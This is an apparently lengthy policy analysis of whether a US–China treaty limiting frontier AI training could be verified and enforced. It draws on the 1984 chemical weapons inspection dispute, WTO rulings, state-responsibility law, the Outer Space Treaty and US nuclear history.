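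The White House has also backed away from much milder measures. In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of his order on voluntary model testing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Sheehan, 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). If a president hesitates over a voluntary programme because of China, it is hard to assume that he or his successors would enforce a binding ceiling without delay.

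Dodge and Hochberg use trade law as evidence against China, but the United States has also failed to comply with a trade ruling. In 2005 Antigua won a World Trade Organization case over American restrictions on online gambling, and two years later a second panel found that the United States had not complied. American courts could not force the government to do so, because Congress had not given WTO decisions direct effect.

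This kind of resistance could temporarily reverse the asymmetry under an AI treaty. Suppose both governments accepted a training ceiling and China ordered its developers to stop, but an American judge suspended the U.S. rule enforcing the ceiling while a lawsuit went ahead. The treaty would then bind Chinese firms and not American ones.

Delay by American firms would still be easier to detect than evasion by Chinese ones. Lawsuits and lobbying campaigns leave public records, and Beijing could read the judge's order on the day it came out. Washington would have no comparable way to learn that a Chinese ministry had quietly told a developer to continue. So the American advantage in compliance is smaller than Dodge and Hochberg suggest, but their point about visibility holds.

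### What Beijing would want

Organising evasion takes a capable state. Officials would have to choose which developers could exceed the limit, supply them with chips and electricity, and keep thousands of people quiet. A government that can do all this can probably also order the same developers to stop. China's political system therefore gives its leaders a choice between complying and cheating, and does not by itself tell us which they would choose. (If Beijing's control turned out to be weaker than it looks, some developers might cheat against its wishes, but that would be a different problem from the one Dodge and Hochberg describe.)

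Proponents of this argument are confident that China strongly prefers AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Several pieces of evidence cast doubt on that preference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that China is sceptical of arms control and would regard any limit on its AI capabilities as a form of it. It attributes this partly to Chinese leaders never having lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and nuclear testing only after that crisis, in 1963.

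In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon, recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing about the nuclear coordination that the superpowers built up during the Cold War. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone with that view sees arms control as a trap for the weaker side and has little reason to be eager for a treaty.

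China has turned down weaker commitments as well. McBride and Thierer mention that it refused to sign a non-binding blueprint on responsible military AI. A government that signed agreements only to exploit them could have signed that one and given up almost nothing. In September 2026 Beijing also rejected a call for an industry slowdown from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. This is weaker evidence, because Amodei's essay also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China would have had good reason to object to that whether or not it meant to keep its promises.

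None of this shows that Beijing would comply with a treaty it had signed. How it regulates its own companies is a better clue. Under the 2023 registration rules, according to Sheehan, a chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of test questions on sensitive subjects. Some developers waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI for industrial applications. The Chinese government was willing to slow its developers down while they were well behind the Americans. But it did so to protect political control, one of its highest priorities. A ceiling on training would require it to give up a source of national power, so the incentive to cheat would be much greater.

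Beijing is more likely to comply where it and Washington fear the same outcome, and supporters of an agreement base most of their argument on this.

### Whether a breach would stay hidden

R Street considers it very unlikely that a government that wanted to cheat would be caught. Inspectors could measure a battleship's tonnage, it argues, but AI has no equivalent measure, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its capability and a compliant research programme looks the same as a forbidden one.

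The 2025 draft would limit chips and the computation they perform, much as naval treaties limited tonnage. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties will not trust each other. They want national intelligence agencies to help find chips through supply chains, electricity use and other traces, and they leave room for the United States and China each to verify compliance independently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that verification should make a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so a run that now takes three months would take more than 25 years. This is a design goal, and nobody has shown that inspectors could achieve it against a determined state.

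R Street's objection that only the honest side would be held back is much more convincing when applied to the draft's research ban than to training. A very large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, while a few researchers with a better algorithm may need neither. As methods improve, smaller clusters, which are easier to hide, also become more dangerous.

The United States would also have to respond to a breach once it detected one. If Washington promptly let American firms resume training, they would lose the months between the breach and its discovery, plus the time needed to restart. That might be a serious loss in a field that moves this fast, but it would not be the permanent restraint that the argument describes. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did very little about it. An AI treaty could fail in the same way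 if American leaders preferred an imperfect agreement to the political consequences of ending it.

### The separate claim that a slowdown favours China

Dodge and Hochberg also object that China gains when everyone else slows down, because it is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them. This objection concerns capability rather than domestic structure, and it is easy to confuse with the one about cheating. Their version does assume cheating, since they say China would be trying to speed up in the meantime. But the objection doesn't need that assumption, because a slowdown usually hurts the leading country more even if both sides comply.

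The objections that a slowdown would help China and that China would cheat partly conflict. If a slowdown helps China, China has a reason to keep the treaty alive, and getting caught cheating would end it. To justify cheating, Beijing would have to believe it could gain more from secret work than from the restraint of its American rivals.

Whether the country that is behind gains from a treaty depends on what the treaty restricts. The 2025 draft bans large new training runs but lets people continue to use existing AI models. American firms would keep the models they already had but lose the chance to extend their lead. Chinese developers who obeyed the treaty could not train models on the scale of the best American ones, though better methods might let them narrow the gap while staying within the training limit.

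Each government tends to see a slowdown as helping the other. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Trump dismissed the September proposals as helping China, while Chinese state media called them an American strategy of containment. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten "trade throttling" if it wants both countries to agree on the pace of development. If they are right, China is least likely to sign the terms that would best address Dodge and Hochberg's concern about the American lead.

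### How supporters of an agreement reply

Beall grants much of the case against China, writing in Townhall that Chinese companies cheat, copy American models and steal chips. He still wants a narrow deal, because an AI system that escapes control or helps someone build a weapon would threaten Beijing even if a Chinese company had made it. Under his proposal, the two countries would coordinate on those dangers and compete on everything else, while the United States tightened its export controls. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also argues that a pact does not require trust, and proposes that the two sides agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes.

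Shared danger is a good reason for a government to restrain its own developers, but a less reliable one when each side thinks it can manage the danger better than its rival. A Chinese official might sincerely fear runaway AI and still conclude that a secret state project would be safer than leaving the technology to the Americans. American officials could reason the same way, so verification would have to detect secret projects in both countries.

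Beall's immediate request was also very small. He wanted one sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared risk, and an official on each side with the power to develop coordination. This would require little of companies. The same is true of the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, which a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites as proof that limited agreements are possible. The statement is evidence that the two governments can agree on words, but very weak evidence about whether Beijing would enforce a costly limit on a company such as Alibaba.

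Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes a position between the two camps. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he judges that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible for now. He proposes that each country improve safety for its own reasons and that the two share some methods for testing dangerous capabilities. American officials would not have to believe Chinese promises, but they could learn from technical conversations whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. He accepts that this might not be enough as the technology advances.

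R Street could accept most of that. It disagrees more sharply with people who want the current dialogue to prepare for a treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to draft guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. R Street wants negotiators to avoid verifiable metrics altogether because it fears they would lead to binding limits. But without work on verification, Washington would be no better able to detect a Chinese breach than it is now.

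## The argument that equal inspection weighs more on state-owned industry

Better inspection would ease the American fear of being the only party that complies, but inspection can also be unequal. A treaty that lets inspectors into state property opens every factory in a country where the government owns them all, but may open few where industry is private. The Soviet Union raised this objection in 1984, when the United States proposed a treaty banning chemical weapons. The dispute is a useful precedent because chemical plants, like data centres, mostly do civilian work.

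### The American draft of 1984

Vice-President George Bush presented the draft on 18 April 1984 to the Conference on Disarmament, a forty-nation negotiating body in Geneva. Verification was the hard part because a chemical weapons plant looks much like an ordinary chemical plant. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Sixtieth Plenary Meeting* (1984), Bush offered an "open invitation", under which each party would admit international inspectors at short notice to its military sites and its government-owned or government-controlled facilities.

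Article X put this offer into treaty language. The American ambassador, Louis Fields, explained it three months later in a speech recorded in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Two Hundred and Seventy-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1984). A party could not refuse an inspection and had to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of a request. Soviet critics gave the same figure. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a UN research institute's guide to the talks, gives 48 hours, which is probably a mistake. The article covered any facility that a government owned or controlled, plus any plant already under routine inspection through other articles.

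Inspection requests would come from a fact-finding panel of two Western countries, two socialist countries and one non-aligned country. The United States and the Soviet Union would both have seats, and any member could start an inspection on its own or on behalf of a country outside the panel. Neither superpower could veto an inspection of its own territory, a power that the 2025 draft agreement on AI would give to both China and the United States.

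Article XI covered everything else, mainly private property. The panel would first decide whether an inspection was justified. The host was supposed to agree "except in the most extraordinary circumstances", but it could refuse if it explained why and suggested another way to settle the concern. If the panel was not satisfied and the host refused again, the matter would go to the UN Security Council.

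The draft had two procedures because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Bernauer writes that the American drafters thought searches of government sites would count as reasonable. A private owner had the right to refuse a search that lacked good cause, and Article XI took account of that right. The distinction made sense in American law, but the article that allowed no refusal covered almost every site in a country where the state owned nearly everything.

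### Moscow's objection and the American answer

Tass, the Soviet news agency, attacked the draft within days. *U.S. plan magnifies checks* (1984), a Reuter report from Moscow in The Press, reports its complaint that all Soviet chemical works were state-owned and would be subject to inspection, while most American ones were private and would not. *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, a Soviet publication from the same year, adds that the draft would cause similar problems for non-aligned and Western countries that had nationalised part of their industry. France, for instance, had nationalised the chemical company Rhône-Poulenc in 1982.

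The Soviets complained partly that inspectors could enter plants that had nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as makers of rocket propellant and explosives, and learn commercial and military secrets there. The Soviet publication also describes a loophole in the American draft, which let private companies produce extremely toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. Moscow wanted each country to confine this work to one specialised plant under strict control. If private plants escaped inspection, the exemption would protect some of the places best equipped to make poison gas. This is the stronger objection, because a loophole for commercial plants would endanger every party, including the United States.

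According to the same publication, a journalist in Washington asked a State Department spokesman the day after Bush's speech whether the clause would cover every Soviet facility but leave out American companies such as Olin Mathieson. The spokesman gave no coherent answer.

On 19 July, Fields said that Article X reached facilities that a government controlled "through contract, other obligations, or regulatory requirements". He argued that the US government regulated private chemical companies so heavily that it controlled them in this sense, so they were fully open to inspection and could not refuse it. He also said that the United States neither wanted nor intended any imbalance, and complained that the critics had ignored his offer to explain the text in private.

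His answer was hard to reconcile with the draft. If regulation was enough to make a private plant "controlled", its owner lost the right of refusal that Article XI preserved, and the constitutional problem returned. Fields had some legal support, since the Supreme Court had allowed warrantless inspections in a few heavily regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing. But a Soviet negotiator had little reason to trust that an American judge, or the next administration, would read "controlled" as broadly as Fields did. Viktor Issraelyan, the chief Soviet negotiator, told the conference about a week later that the American clarifications had "done nothing to change our over-all assessment", as The Press' *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984) reports.

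### How the two sides moved

In April 1986 the United States conceded part of the point by extending inspection without refusal to any facility, private or state-owned, that supplied goods or services to the government. Bernauer explains that the aim was to avoid discriminating against countries with little or no private chemical industry. The amendment suggests that Fields's reading of "controlled" had not settled the matter. A chemical company that sold only to private customers was still outside Article X.

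The Soviet Union kept asking exactly which facilities the American proposal covered. It wanted to include every private plant, even those that American multinationals owned in other countries, and was still pressing the point in September 1989. It had already conceded the main principle in August 1987, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that it would accept mandatory inspections with no right of refusal. Bernauer attributes that year's agreement on several old Western demands to the new Soviet position and better East-West relations.

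This order of events makes it unlikely that discrimination against state-owned industry was the main obstacle. The Soviet government accepted inspections without a right of refusal while the argument over private plants was still going on. It had also resisted mandatory inspections throughout the 1970s, before anyone had drafted Article X. In 1984, American sources suspected that Moscow did not want to help Ronald Reagan's re-election campaign, while the Soviet publication claimed that Washington had written an unacceptable draft so that Congress would pay for new chemical weapons. Even if Moscow used the objection partly as an excuse, it had found a real flaw in the text, which Washington then tried to fix.

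The United States later reconsidered how much it wanted to open to inspection. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a brief from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that opposed the treaty, lists the dropped demand for inspections "any time, anywhere" among Washington's concessions.

The final convention, which opened for signature in 1993, applies regardless of ownership. A party can request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, and the host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. The American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* apply the treaty's requirements to commercial companies and individuals, but Smithson reports in *Still Rudderless* that Washington had still not declared its private chemical plants two years after the treaty took effect.

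The parties therefore solved the coverage problem by including everyone. The argument has two other grounds, which do not depend on which plants a treaty covers.

### Whose wrong a breach is

The legal consequences of a forbidden act can depend on who commits it. If a laboratory inside a Chinese ministry carried out a banned training run, the run would be attributed to China, and China would be in breach however carefully it had supervised the laboratory. China could not plead that the laboratory had disobeyed orders, because under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for its organs' official conduct even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions.

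If a private American company had carried out the run instead, and the treaty had required only due diligence, the United States would have broken the treaty only by failing to supervise the company properly.

The International Court of Justice considered both kinds of responsibility in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. It declined to attribute the killings to Serbia, because the Bosnian Serb forces were not Serbian state organs and Serbia did not have effective control of the operation. But it found that Serbia had breached a separate duty to prevent genocide. It awarded no compensation for this breach, because nobody had shown with enough certainty that Serbia could have averted the killings by acting. A state that commits a wrong itself owes full reparation, so the amount a state owes can depend heavily on which kind of responsibility applies.

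Compensation would probably matter less under an AI treaty than the right to respond. If a Chinese state laboratory broke a training ceiling, the United States could treat the run as a breach by China and, if the breach was serious enough, suspend its own obligations. If a private American company did the same despite diligent government supervision, China would face an equally dangerous model but have no American breach to respond to. China could still withdraw if the treaty allowed it, but it would then be the party that ended the agreement.

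State organs do not train most of China's leading models, which limits this inequality. Even state-owned companies usually count as separate from the state, so automatic attribution would affect ministry laboratories and military institutes much more than DeepSeek or Alibaba. It would also apply to the Pentagon's own laboratories. The inequality would disappear if the treaty required states to ensure that no prohibited training run took place, as the 2025 draft can be read to do, because a run by any developer would then put its state in breach.

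China's influence over private companies could still increase its burden in another way. In the Bosnian case, the court said that what a state must do to prevent genocide depends partly on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. If a tribunal applied similar reasoning to AI, it might expect more from Beijing, which can stop a founder from leaving the country, than from Washington. Identical training runs by a private company in each country could then count as a failure of diligence by China but not by the United States. A tribunal might not extend the court's reasoning this far, since the duty to prevent genocide is unusually demanding.

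### What inspectors learn

The argument also rests on secrecy. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit their weapons, but each wants proof that the other is complying. Monitoring has to provide that proof without giving the other side a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring can do this, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off between transparency and security in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

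Their theory applies to any country with military secrets, whoever owns its factories. It supports the Soviet complaint only if a closed state has more left to reveal, which was plausible in 1984. Congress published defence budgets and testimony, and American companies reported to their shareholders, so a Soviet inspector in the United States would often have learned less new information than an American inspector in the Soviet Union. Bush insisted that openness would burden every state, including his own. He was right about both countries, but the burden on the Soviet Union may well have been heavier.

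An AI treaty could repeat this difference in some areas and reverse it in others. The 2025 draft's register of large computing clusters would also be a list of targets. American developers announce many of their biggest data centres, and company filings and local planning records disclose more. If less is known about Chinese sites, China would give up more by registering them.

Inspection of training methods may hurt American developers more, because their code is probably more valuable to a rival. Beijing could pass what its inspectors learned to Chinese developers, with whom it has closer ties than Washington has with American ones. Washington could try the same, but it would have to choose which of several competing private companies to inform. Inspection could thus expose more about China's military and industrial organisation and more about America's commercial technology, and it is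 unclear which loss would be greater.

British trials suggest that careful procedures can reduce the burden of inspection. Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, described six practice inspections at sensitive sites (Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*). In the early trials, inspectors had to fight for each bit of access. When they finally got into a building and found it empty, they often became more suspicious.

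The hosts then let the inspectors choose which areas to enter. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could enter 20% of the bunkers, after staff had covered sensitive features. At a plant that made nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones and allowed access to up to 20% of them. Cooper reports that the inspectors, one of whom was a nuclear scientist, could not work out what the building was for.

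The free choice of zones does not reliably expose a small hidden stock of chemical weapons, so Cooper was too optimistic in thinking that it effectively ruled out hidden weapons. Inspectors who enter eight of forty zones have an 80% chance of missing contraband that sits in only one, though the chance of missing all of it falls to about 14% if it is spread over eight. A very large training run looks more like contraband spread over eight zones, and a small research project more like contraband in one. The trials were also national rehearsals, so they did not show how the hosts would treat a rival's inspectors.

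The trade-off is therefore easier to manage for large training runs than for research. It also depends less on who owns a data centre than on whether sensitive government work takes place there.

### Defining a state entity

A treaty that treats state and private developers differently has to define the two groups. Trade lawyers have argued over a similar question since 2008, when China challenged American duties on Chinese steel pipe, tyres and woven sacks at the World Trade Organization (DS379). WTO rules allow a country to impose duties that offset foreign subsidies, and a subsidy can come from a government or from "any public body". The US Commerce Department had treated Chinese state-owned suppliers as public bodies, mainly because the state held a majority of their shares. This allowed the department to count the cheap steel they sold to pipe makers as a subsidy.

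A WTO panel accepted in 2010 that government control was enough to make a company a public body. In March 2011 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, reversed that decision. It held that a public body must be an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority", and that majority ownership does not prove that a company has such authority.

The Appellate Body nonetheless upheld the American finding about China's state-owned commercial banks. Commerce had more evidence about the banks, including a Chinese law that required them to lend under the guidance of state industrial policy. The Appellate Body therefore treated two groups of companies differently even though they had the same majority shareholder.

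The United States never accepted this definition. The ruling was among its reasons for blocking new appointments to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals after December 2019. A month later the United States, the European Union and Japan said in a joint statement that the interpretation undermined the subsidy rules.

Governments tend to favour whichever definition exposes more of the other side's economy. Washington wanted a broad definition of the Chinese state in DS379 because it could then penalise more Chinese exports. In Geneva, Moscow wanted inspections that covered every American company. If an AI treaty placed heavier duties on state entities, Beijing could cite the 2011 DS379 ruling to argue that few of its developers were state entities, and Washington would have to prove that companies with private owners were exercising state power. That ruling took about two and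 a half years, much too slow for an inspection that has to begin within 24 hours.

### Chinese AI developers under these tests

The Soviet analogy is weakest on ownership. The Soviet state owned nearly every chemical plant, whereas private investors own most of DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba. An AI treaty that limited inspection to state-owned developers would be ineffective more than unequal, because it would cover some Chinese laboratories but miss most of the leading companies in both countries.

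Other tests would divide developers differently:

| Who is open to inspection | Likely effect in China | Likely effect in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers the state owns | Covers state laboratories but few leading companies | Covers government laboratories but no leading company |
| Bodies with governmental authority, as in DS379 | Covers ministries and perhaps a few companies | Covers federal agencies |
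| Developers the state controls, in Fields's broad sense | Covers nearly all | Covers government contractors, and others only if regulation is heavy enough |
| Suppliers to the government, as in the 1986 amendment | Probably covers many | Covers OpenAI and other companies with federal customers |
| Everyone under the state's jurisdiction | Covers all | Covers all |

Fields's 1984 answer would be less convincing for AI than it was for chemicals. He could point to heavy regulation of American chemical companies, but Washington's main testing programme for AI models is voluntary, and Beijing has broader powers over its developers. A test based on government control would therefore probably cover more Chinese developers than American ones, even though private investors own many of the companies on both sides. Moscow complained of a similar imbalance in Article X.

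A test based on government contracts would be fairer, and it has a precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles, Soviet inspectors monitored a rocket-motor plant in Utah owned by a private military supplier, while American inspectors monitored a state missile plant at Votkinsk. But a contract test would miss a developer that sold only to consumers and businesses, however capable its models were.

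Only the jurisdiction test reliably covers the companies that matter in both countries. The chemical convention and the 2025 draft for AI both use it. But this test lacks the allowance that Article XI made for private owners. The United States would have to promise foreign inspectors access to property that the Constitution protects from unreasonable searches, while China would face far fewer legal obstacles in making the same promise.

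## The argument that a treaty would bring American AI under state control

Before the United States could promise foreign inspectors access to private data centres, the federal government would need the power to let them in. Some opponents of international AI rules worry that such powers would lead to state control of AI companies. They argue that a government that signs a treaty must answer to the other parties for what its companies do, and that it will take control of those companies because it cannot answer for them otherwise. They also argue that governments seldom give up control once they have it. If these opponents are right, a treaty with China would make the American AI industry more like China's.

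### Who makes the argument

Senior American officials have made parts of this argument. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said that obsessions with risk become excuses for "bureaucratic management and centralization" and increase the danger of people using AI for "tyrannical control". He also repeated that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered an alternative called "innovation sovereignty", meaning partnerships among free-market economies. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

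None of these officials sets out all three steps. Trump mostly complains that foreign rules would slow American growth, and Kratsios objects to international bureaucracies. Both men fear foreign control, which is different from fearing federal control. In practice, though, foreign control would involve federal control, because an international body has no police in the United States. Federal officials would have to carry out its decisions, and they would need domestic powers to do it.

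Trump seems comfortable with federal power over AI and seems to object more to sharing control with foreigners than to control itself. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control the technology but added that the United States would watch it closely through the Department of Justice (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that earlier that month he had claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

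The heads of the companies that Washington would take over are less worried about international rules. Amodei had asked developers to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly supported him, and both were due to brief the UN Security Council the day after Trump's speech. They may have mixed motives, since large developers can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. Kratsios warned in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents". The Cato Institute and the James Madison Institute, two American free-market think tanks, have also warned about licensing AI, but they were discussing domestic rules, not treaties.

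### A ladder of control

"State control" can mean anything from a form that a company fills in to a government that owns the company. It helps to separate five levels, from the lightest to the heaviest:

1. Reporting: the developer tells the government about its chips, training runs or incidents.
2. Testing before release: officials examine a finished model but cannot block it.
3. Licensing: the developer may not train or release a model without permission.
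4. Continuous inspection: inspectors monitor the data centre while it operates.
5. Nationalisation: the government owns or runs the developer.

Governments do not always move through these levels in order. The Commerce Department went straight to licensing with its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. But the ranking can still be used to ask which level a government must reach to carry out a particular duty.

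| Treaty duty | Lowest level that could carry it out |
| --- | --- |
| Alert the other party to a serious AI incident | Reporting |
| Declare large computing clusters and training runs | Reporting, with some power to check |
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Testing before release |
| Hold back a model that fails the test | Licensing |
| Keep all training below a ceiling | Licensing near the ceiling, and continuous inspection if the other party must be able to check |
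| Stop certain kinds of research | Continuous inspection, which may not be enough |
| Reserve frontier training for governments | Nationalisation, or a ban on private training |

Only the last duty requires the state to replace private developers, and few people propose it. One proposal that comes close is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which would give a single international body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. The strictest duty in the 2025 draft agreement is continuous inspection. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 requires only reporting.

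A nervous government might still take over a developer even if a treaty did not require it, because ownership looks like the safest way to ensure compliance. If the United States had promised only its best efforts, a takeover could make it responsible for the developer's breaches, which would be a legal reason to avoid one. If it had promised results, ownership would not add to its legal responsibility. People who fear nationalisation therefore have reason to check whether the text says "prevent" or "take reasonable measures to prevent".

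### Why a training ban goes further than a testing duty

Testing applies to a model that already exists, so officials have to be involved only near the end of development. The company still decides what to train, and it keeps its business if the model passes. It could not easily hide an untested release, because it has to show a model to customers to sell it.

A company can break a training ban without releasing anything. It could use the forbidden model internally, for example to speed up its own research, and outsiders might never see it. Officials would therefore have to inspect private data centres before there was any model to examine. They would have to do so continuously, because a cluster running permitted work could start a forbidden run the next day, whereas they can carry out a testing duty with occasional access.

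The two also differ commercially. Testing delays revenue by weeks, while a ban on larger training runs removes much of the reason investors paid for chips and researchers, so companies would have more to gain from evading it or fighting it in court. Some might ask for public money to survive. If the government also bought up chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest, it would own a great deal of AI hardware even if it never owned a developer.

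The most important detail may be whether the treaty exempts government laboratories. If the ban covers military and other government laboratories, as the ceiling in the 2025 draft does, the state also gives up frontier training and gains little by owning a developer. If government laboratories were exempt, they could become the only places in the United States where anyone could legally train a frontier model, which would put frontier AI under state control without the government buying any companies.

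### Private companies in space

The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for private companies more directly than most treaties do, so it is a demanding test of the claim that such responsibility leads to state ownership. The negotiations also began with a proposal for complete state control.

A UN legal subcommittee on outer space first met in Geneva from 28 May to 20 June 1962. The United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962) contains a Soviet draft declaration under which all space activities would belong "solely and exclusively" to states. The United States had a practical reason to object, since the American telephone company AT&T had built and paid for Telstar, a communications satellite that a NASA rocket put into orbit on 10 July, the day after the date on the report. The American proposals in Geneva dealt with accidents and rescue.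 One would have made states liable for damage from their launches regardless of fault. The subcommittee did not agree on any of the proposals.

The two governments reached a compromise the following year while negotiating the General Assembly's declaration of December 1963, according to Masson-Zwaan (2023) in *Widening the horizons of outer space law*. Companies could operate in space, but their governments would bear international responsibility for them and would have to authorise and supervise them. On 1 August 1966, a working group accepted almost the same wording for a binding treaty, as the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966) shows. That wording became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which entered into force in October 1967. Under Article VI, private activities in space "shall require authorization and continuing supervision".

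The United States thus accepted responsibility for its companies so that space would stay open to them. It then built a licensing system piece by piece. According to Montgomery (2018), in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, the Federal Communications Commission oversees communications satellites, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration oversees satellites that observe the Earth, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees launches, re-entries and spaceports.

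American officials have stretched export law when they lacked a more suitable statute. In 1982, a Texas company needed an arms export licence for the first private American rocket launch into space, because officials treated the launch as an export. Congress did not pass a statute on commercial launches until 1984. The Commerce Department used export law in a similar way when it wrote to Anthropic in 2026.

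Some of the demand for authorisation came from people who wanted less government. Dula, a Texas space lawyer, called for minimum regulation in his 1985 article *Private Sector Activities in Outer Space*, but also argued that business needed "a simple and flexible legal regime" for authorisation and supervision before it could develop space. He compared space with early aviation, arguing that investors would probably not have risked enough money to start the airlines if the federal government had been unable to designate routes and set safety standards.

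American experience also shows that a government can be responsible for a company's actions without owning it. The treaty made states liable for damage from launches on their territory, and in 1988 Congress responded by requiring launch companies to buy insurance and providing for the government to cover part of any larger claim. Insurance would be much less useful under an AI treaty, because if an American company trained a forbidden model, China would probably want the model destroyed and compensation would be a poor substitute.

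Nearly sixty years after the Outer Space Treaty took effect, a private American company, SpaceX, launches more rockets than any government. It depends heavily on government contracts and, as a result of the treaty's Article VI, needs a licence to launch, but the government has not nationalised it.

### Whether Article VI alone can stop a company

American lawyers disagree about whether an agency can use Article VI to keep a company out of space when Congress has not made any agency responsible for what the company plans to do there. The question arose in 1999, when the company INTRASPACE wanted to operate a nuclear-powered space tug. The FAA, which reviews the cargo of every launch it licenses, could find no agency with "continuing regulatory or supervisory control" over the tug in orbit. The FAA said in a draft letter to the company that it would not license the launch without a favourable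 cargo review.

The agency's later decisions were inconsistent. In 2004 it approved a prototype orbiting habitat from Bigelow Aerospace without raising the problem. Ten years later it encouraged Bigelow to keep investing in a lunar habitat but withheld final approval. In 2016 it approved a lunar mission by Moon Express and said that the approval satisfied Article VI because the agency could enforce the promises in the company's application. It also warned that "future missions may require additional authority".

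Montgomery argues that the FAA cannot rely on Article VI in this way. Under American law, some treaties take effect in the courts as soon as the country ratifies them, while others need a statute first. She puts Article VI in the second group because it requires governments to set up a future system of authorisation and lets them decide which activities it covers. She concludes that a company may carry out an activity without permission until Congress assigns that activity to an agency. She does not claim that the United States would then be meeting its international obligations, or that leaving such companies unregulated would be good policy.

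The FAA has a better argument from its own statute, which lets it block a launch that would jeopardise a US foreign policy interest. Causing the country to break a treaty might well count. If so, the treaty broadens the agency's existing power without giving it a new one. No court appears to have settled the matter, and the uncertainty caused problems of its own. Montgomery reports that some companies' investors already believed a private operator needed government permission.

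This is the best support space law offers for the fear of state control. The FAA licensed launches, and the Outer Space Treaty gave it a reason to claim a say over what companies did on the Moon. A similar AI treaty could encourage the Commerce Department to treat a broadly worded power over exports as a power over training. But a treaty that requires state control need not lead to heavy regulation. In August 2025, in an order intended to reduce the burden on space companies, Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising novel missions covered by Article VI of the treaty.

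The comparison with AI fails on verification. No foreign inspector checks whether the FAA is supervising Moon Express properly, so the United States could decide for itself that promises in an application amounted to continuing supervision. China would be unlikely to accept promises from OpenAI or Anthropic as evidence that the companies were obeying a limit on training.

### Ownership of nuclear technology

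The American nuclear industry did begin under state ownership, but no treaty was responsible for it. In August 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission and made the government the owner of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private ownership and international inspection came later:

| Year | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 1946 | Congress establishes a state monopoly |
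| 1954 | Companies may own reactors under licence, but the government still owns the fuel |
| 1964 | Companies may own the fuel |
| 1970 | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force |
| 1980 | An agreement opening American civilian sites to international inspectors takes effect |
| 2009 | A protocol giving inspectors more information and access takes effect |

If international control led to state ownership, one would expect these dates in the opposite order. The 1954 opening followed President Eisenhower's proposal for international cooperation in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The statute that let companies own reactors also let the government share nuclear technology with other countries, so private ownership and international cooperation were clearly compatible. Eisenhower's proposal was probably not the main reason for private ownership, since American companies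 wanted to build power stations and the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly on the bomb.

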